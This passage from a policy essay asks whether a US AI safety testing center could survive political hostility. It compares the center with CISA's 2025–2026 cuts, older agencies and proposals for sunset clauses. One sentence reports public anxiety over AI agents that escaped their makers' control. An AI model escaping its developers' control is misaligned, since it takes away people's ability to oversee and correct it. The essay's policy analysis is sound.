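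The gap in risk between agencies created by order and those created by statute should hold up better, because an order is still easier to undo than a law. But an agency may get a statute because it already has support, in which case passing one for the center would not cut its risk in half. Agencies can also last without a statute. Howell and Lewis (2002), in *Agencies by Presidential Design*, report that a solid majority of the agencies in the government's official directory were created by executive action. The National Security Agency, for example, began with an executive order in 1952 and still exists.

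### The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency

The closest recent comparison is the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). It helps federal agencies, states, cities and companies protect their computer systems, mostly through advice and services that outsiders are free to refuse. Congress created it in November 2018 out of an older office in the Department of Homeland Security. The agency was six years old when Trump returned to office.

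Trump had signed the law that created CISA, so a survey of party control would show no hostile turnover. His administration was hostile to the agency because of its work on elections and false information online. Temple-Raston and Smalley (2025) reported in *Trump administration planning major workforce cuts at CISA* that in April 2025 the agency was planning to remove about 1,300 people, and that the White House still resented what it saw as the agency's part in suppressing conservative views. CISA's acting head, Gottumukkala (2026), told Congress in February 2026 that 2,341 employees remained. By August 2026 nearly 1,000 people, almost a third of the workforce, had been fired or had quit, as Greig (2026) reported in *Lawmakers call for investigation into impact of CISA staffing cuts*.

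Congress resisted some of this. The administration wanted to cut the agency's 2026 budget by $495 million, but a Republican-chaired House panel approved a cut of $135 million (CyberScoop's *House committee sets CISA budget cut at $135M, not Trump's $495M*). The bill negotiators announced in January 2026 provided $2.6 billion, a cut of $268 million, according to a summary by the House Appropriations Committee Democrats, *Homeland Security*. That cut was about 46 percent smaller than the one the administration wanted. The bill also set aside $20 million for hiring, and an accompanying statement directed the agency to keep the workforce Congress was funding (Nextgov/FCW's *CISA budget bill would require agency to maintain 'sufficient' staffing levels* (2026)).

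Greig reported that dozens of states warned the cuts would endanger local cybersecurity, and that companies and local officials told a senator the agency had become less responsive. In June 2026 Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, asked whether the agency could still support the regions properly (DiMolfetta (2026), *Sen. Warner probes whether cyber agency workforce cuts weakened state support*). By September it had about 250 prospective hires awaiting clearance and was prioritizing operational teams and regional staff, according to DiMolfetta's *CISA has roughly 250 prospective hires awaiting clearance, agency chief says* (2026). Both the complaints and a rise in cyberattacks may have contributed to this hiring.

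The administration's budget request for 2027 nevertheless proposed eliminating nearly 900 more positions. SiliconANGLE's *White House targets Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency with $707M budget cut* (2026) lists "external engagement" and support for state and local elections among the proposed cuts. These parts of the agency deal most with outsiders, so cutting them would also make it harder to win new defenders.

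Companies organized more visibly for a legal protection than for the agency itself. In November 2026, 35 industry groups pressed Congress to renew a 2015 law that protects companies from lawsuits when they share information about cyberattacks (DiMolfetta (2026), *Companies warn cyber threat sharing could suffer without new legal protections*). The law benefits them whether the agency has 2,000 employees or 3,000. AI developers might likewise fight for a legal advantage that comes with passing a government test but care much less about the staff who run the test.

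CISA had a statute, users in every state and about 260 times the US AI center's budget. It still lost almost a third of its staff, and the center will not be as old as CISA was then until late 2029. CISA's defenders seem to have limited the damage without preventing it.

### What could speed up or slow down the clock

Older cases suggest a rough timetable. Power companies defended the mercury limits six years after the government set them, the health research agency had visible industry support after seven years, and the Manufacturing Extension Partnership had enough support after ten to get its funding limit removed. Counted from November 2023, those intervals end between late 2029 and late 2033, too late for the January 2029 inauguration. This timetable also draws only on cases in which defenders appeared, and the Office of Technology Assessment never gained enough of them in 23 years.

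An AI body might gain defenders sooner because people are paying attention. *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026), an Associated Press story published by ABC News in November, described growing public anxiety over AI agents that had escaped their makers' control. So far that anxiety has done little for the US center. After those reports, Trump asked AI companies for "tremendous self-policing."

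A serious accident could change that within months. After the toy recalls of 2007, Congress took about a year to strengthen a product safety agency it had neglected for decades. But an accident can also lead Congress to abolish an agency. Carpenter and Lewis give the example of the Federal Home Loan Bank Board, which Congress abolished in 1989 after the savings and loan crisis, dividing its work among other regulators. The board had supervised the lenders that failed, whereas people could blame the product safety agency's failures on a lack of staff and powers. An AI center with $10 million and no power to compel tests could make the same excuse, unless it had just tested the model that caused the harm and found nothing wrong. Congress might also give the money to a larger security agency instead.

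Companies may come to rely on government tests. If an insurer charged less to cover a tested model, or a state accepted a federal test in place of its own audit, closing the center would cost developers money. Test results also go out of date as soon as a new model appears, so users would need new tests every few months.

The main reason to expect an AI body to gain defenders more slowly is that people would see little of its work. If testers find that a model gives dangerous help with a virus and the developer fixes it before release, nobody falls ill, so people don't know whom to thank. Parents had the same difficulty with safe cribs, but with AI the test itself may also be secret.

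Few people would lose anything if a body that only advises were closed, which also makes it slower to gain defenders. Unless governments attach money or legal consequences to the AI institutes' tests, the institutes seem likely to fare more like the Office of Technology Assessment than like the power companies.

### What founders could do in the first five years

An AI body could gain defenders by serving more users, but its budget would limit how many it could serve. If the US center gave 200 hospitals a $50,000 review of the AI systems they use, it would spend its whole $10 million and have nothing left for testing new models. Shared tools and written guidance cost less per user, but each user would lose less if the tools and guidance disappeared. A body could do better by choosing a few groups already represented by strong associations, such as hospitals and banks, and giving them something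 they need every year.

Regional offices would put jobs in more legislators' districts. The Manufacturing Extension Partnership did this cheaply by paying local centers, and an AI body could similarly pay universities to run testing laboratories. Regional offices would be hard to staff, though, because the House bill on the US center allows up to 15 technical experts outside the normal pay limits, so ten offices would get one or two each. Tests that involve weapons or unreleased models also need secure facilities, which are expensive to duplicate.

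Published results would let outsiders see what the body does. The Associated Press compares AI testing with car safety, where a federal agency crashes cars into walls and shares the results with the public. Buyers can compare the ratings and manufacturers advertise the good ones, so both have some use for the agency. But an AI developer can refuse to share an unreleased model, while a carmaker cannot stop the government from buying and crashing its cars. If the center published a bad score, it might lose its access. It could also make a determined enemy, as the health research agency did with its guideline on back pain. Some results would help people misuse a model, so the center could never publish everything.

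An early statute offers the clearest protection against a minister acting alone. Founders may have to make concessions to get one, such as the ban on state rules that accompanied the center's legal basis in the larger 2026 draft bill. A statute's definitions can also become outdated quickly. Michael Daniel, who leads an alliance of companies that share information about cyberattacks, told Roll Call that the 2015 information-sharing law could probably cover much of what AI requires, but he wanted Congress to add distillation attacks, in which someone copies a model by training another on its answers.

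If the companies being tested helped fund an AI body, it would rely less on Congress and more on those companies. To limit that reliance, the Federation of American Scientists proposes a federal clearinghouse that would accredit private auditors, collect fees from AI companies that choose to take part, and assign each company an auditor. Companies could then no longer pick a lenient auditor.

The federation argues for its proposal on grounds of independence, but the proposal would also create defenders. Auditing firms would earn part of their income through the clearinghouse, much as the local manufacturing centers depend on their federal program. However, the fees would be voluntary, so a developer that disliked its audit could leave. If five developers each paid $6 million a year, one departure would cut the budget by a fifth.

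Funding an agency through fees does not keep opponents away, either. Industry fees have funded the board that oversees auditors of public companies since Congress created it in 2002, but in 2025 the House voted to close it and move its work to the Securities and Exchange Commission. The provision failed only because the Senate's parliamentarian ruled it out of the budget bill.

### The case for a body that is easy to end

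All of this assumes that an AI body ought to last, but there is a respectable argument that it should not, at least in its first form. Nobody knows yet which tests predict real harm, and a body designed around chatbots may be badly suited to agents that work unsupervised for days. Once auditors, laboratories and companies depend on one way of testing, they have reason to defend it even after better methods appear, so the groups that protect the body's useful work would also protect its mistakes.

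Theodore Lowi thought agencies became harder to end as they aged, so in *The End of Liberalism* he proposed that the founding statute of every federal agency should expire after five to ten years, so that Congress would have to reconsider it. In his 2007 article "Temporary Legislation", the legal scholar Jacob Gersen argued more narrowly that legislatures should generally prefer temporary laws when they respond to newly recognized risks, because they will know more when the laws come up for renewal.

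The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, a bill from senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, applies this reasoning to AI. It would set up a testing program in the Energy Department. According to the bill tracker LegisTrack, the program would last seven years, Congress could renew it, and it would have to draw up a detailed plan for permanent federal oversight. The temporary program would thus help Congress design the permanent one.

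Renewal depends on who holds power when the law expires as well as on what people have learned. The 2015 information-sharing law shows the problem. It expired at the end of September 2025, although members of both parties supported it, a House committee had voted unanimously to renew it, and the Trump administration wanted a ten-year extension (CyberScoop). Rand Paul, who chairs the responsible Senate committee, refused to allow a long renewal without an amendment on free speech (Roll Call, *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate*, 2026). Congress has since extended the law for short periods, most recently until December 11, 2026 (DiMolfetta, *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization*, 2026).

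The practical damage has been modest. Daniel told Roll Call that he had not seen "too much change" among companies already sharing information, though the uncertainty may have discouraged new ones from starting. For a young AI body, discouraging new participants would be the more serious effect. An insurer will hesitate to base its prices on a government test that may not exist in two years, so an expiry date can delay the reliance that would lead the insurer to defend the body.

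Founders can also ask for a review of the agency without setting a date for it to expire. The EU's AI Act requires the Commission to assess by August 2028 whether the AI Office has enough powers and resources, and the office stays open if nobody acts on the findings. Legislators may ignore a review more easily than a deadline, so a badly designed body could stay open, but a single committee chairman could not end a useful one by refusing to hold a vote.
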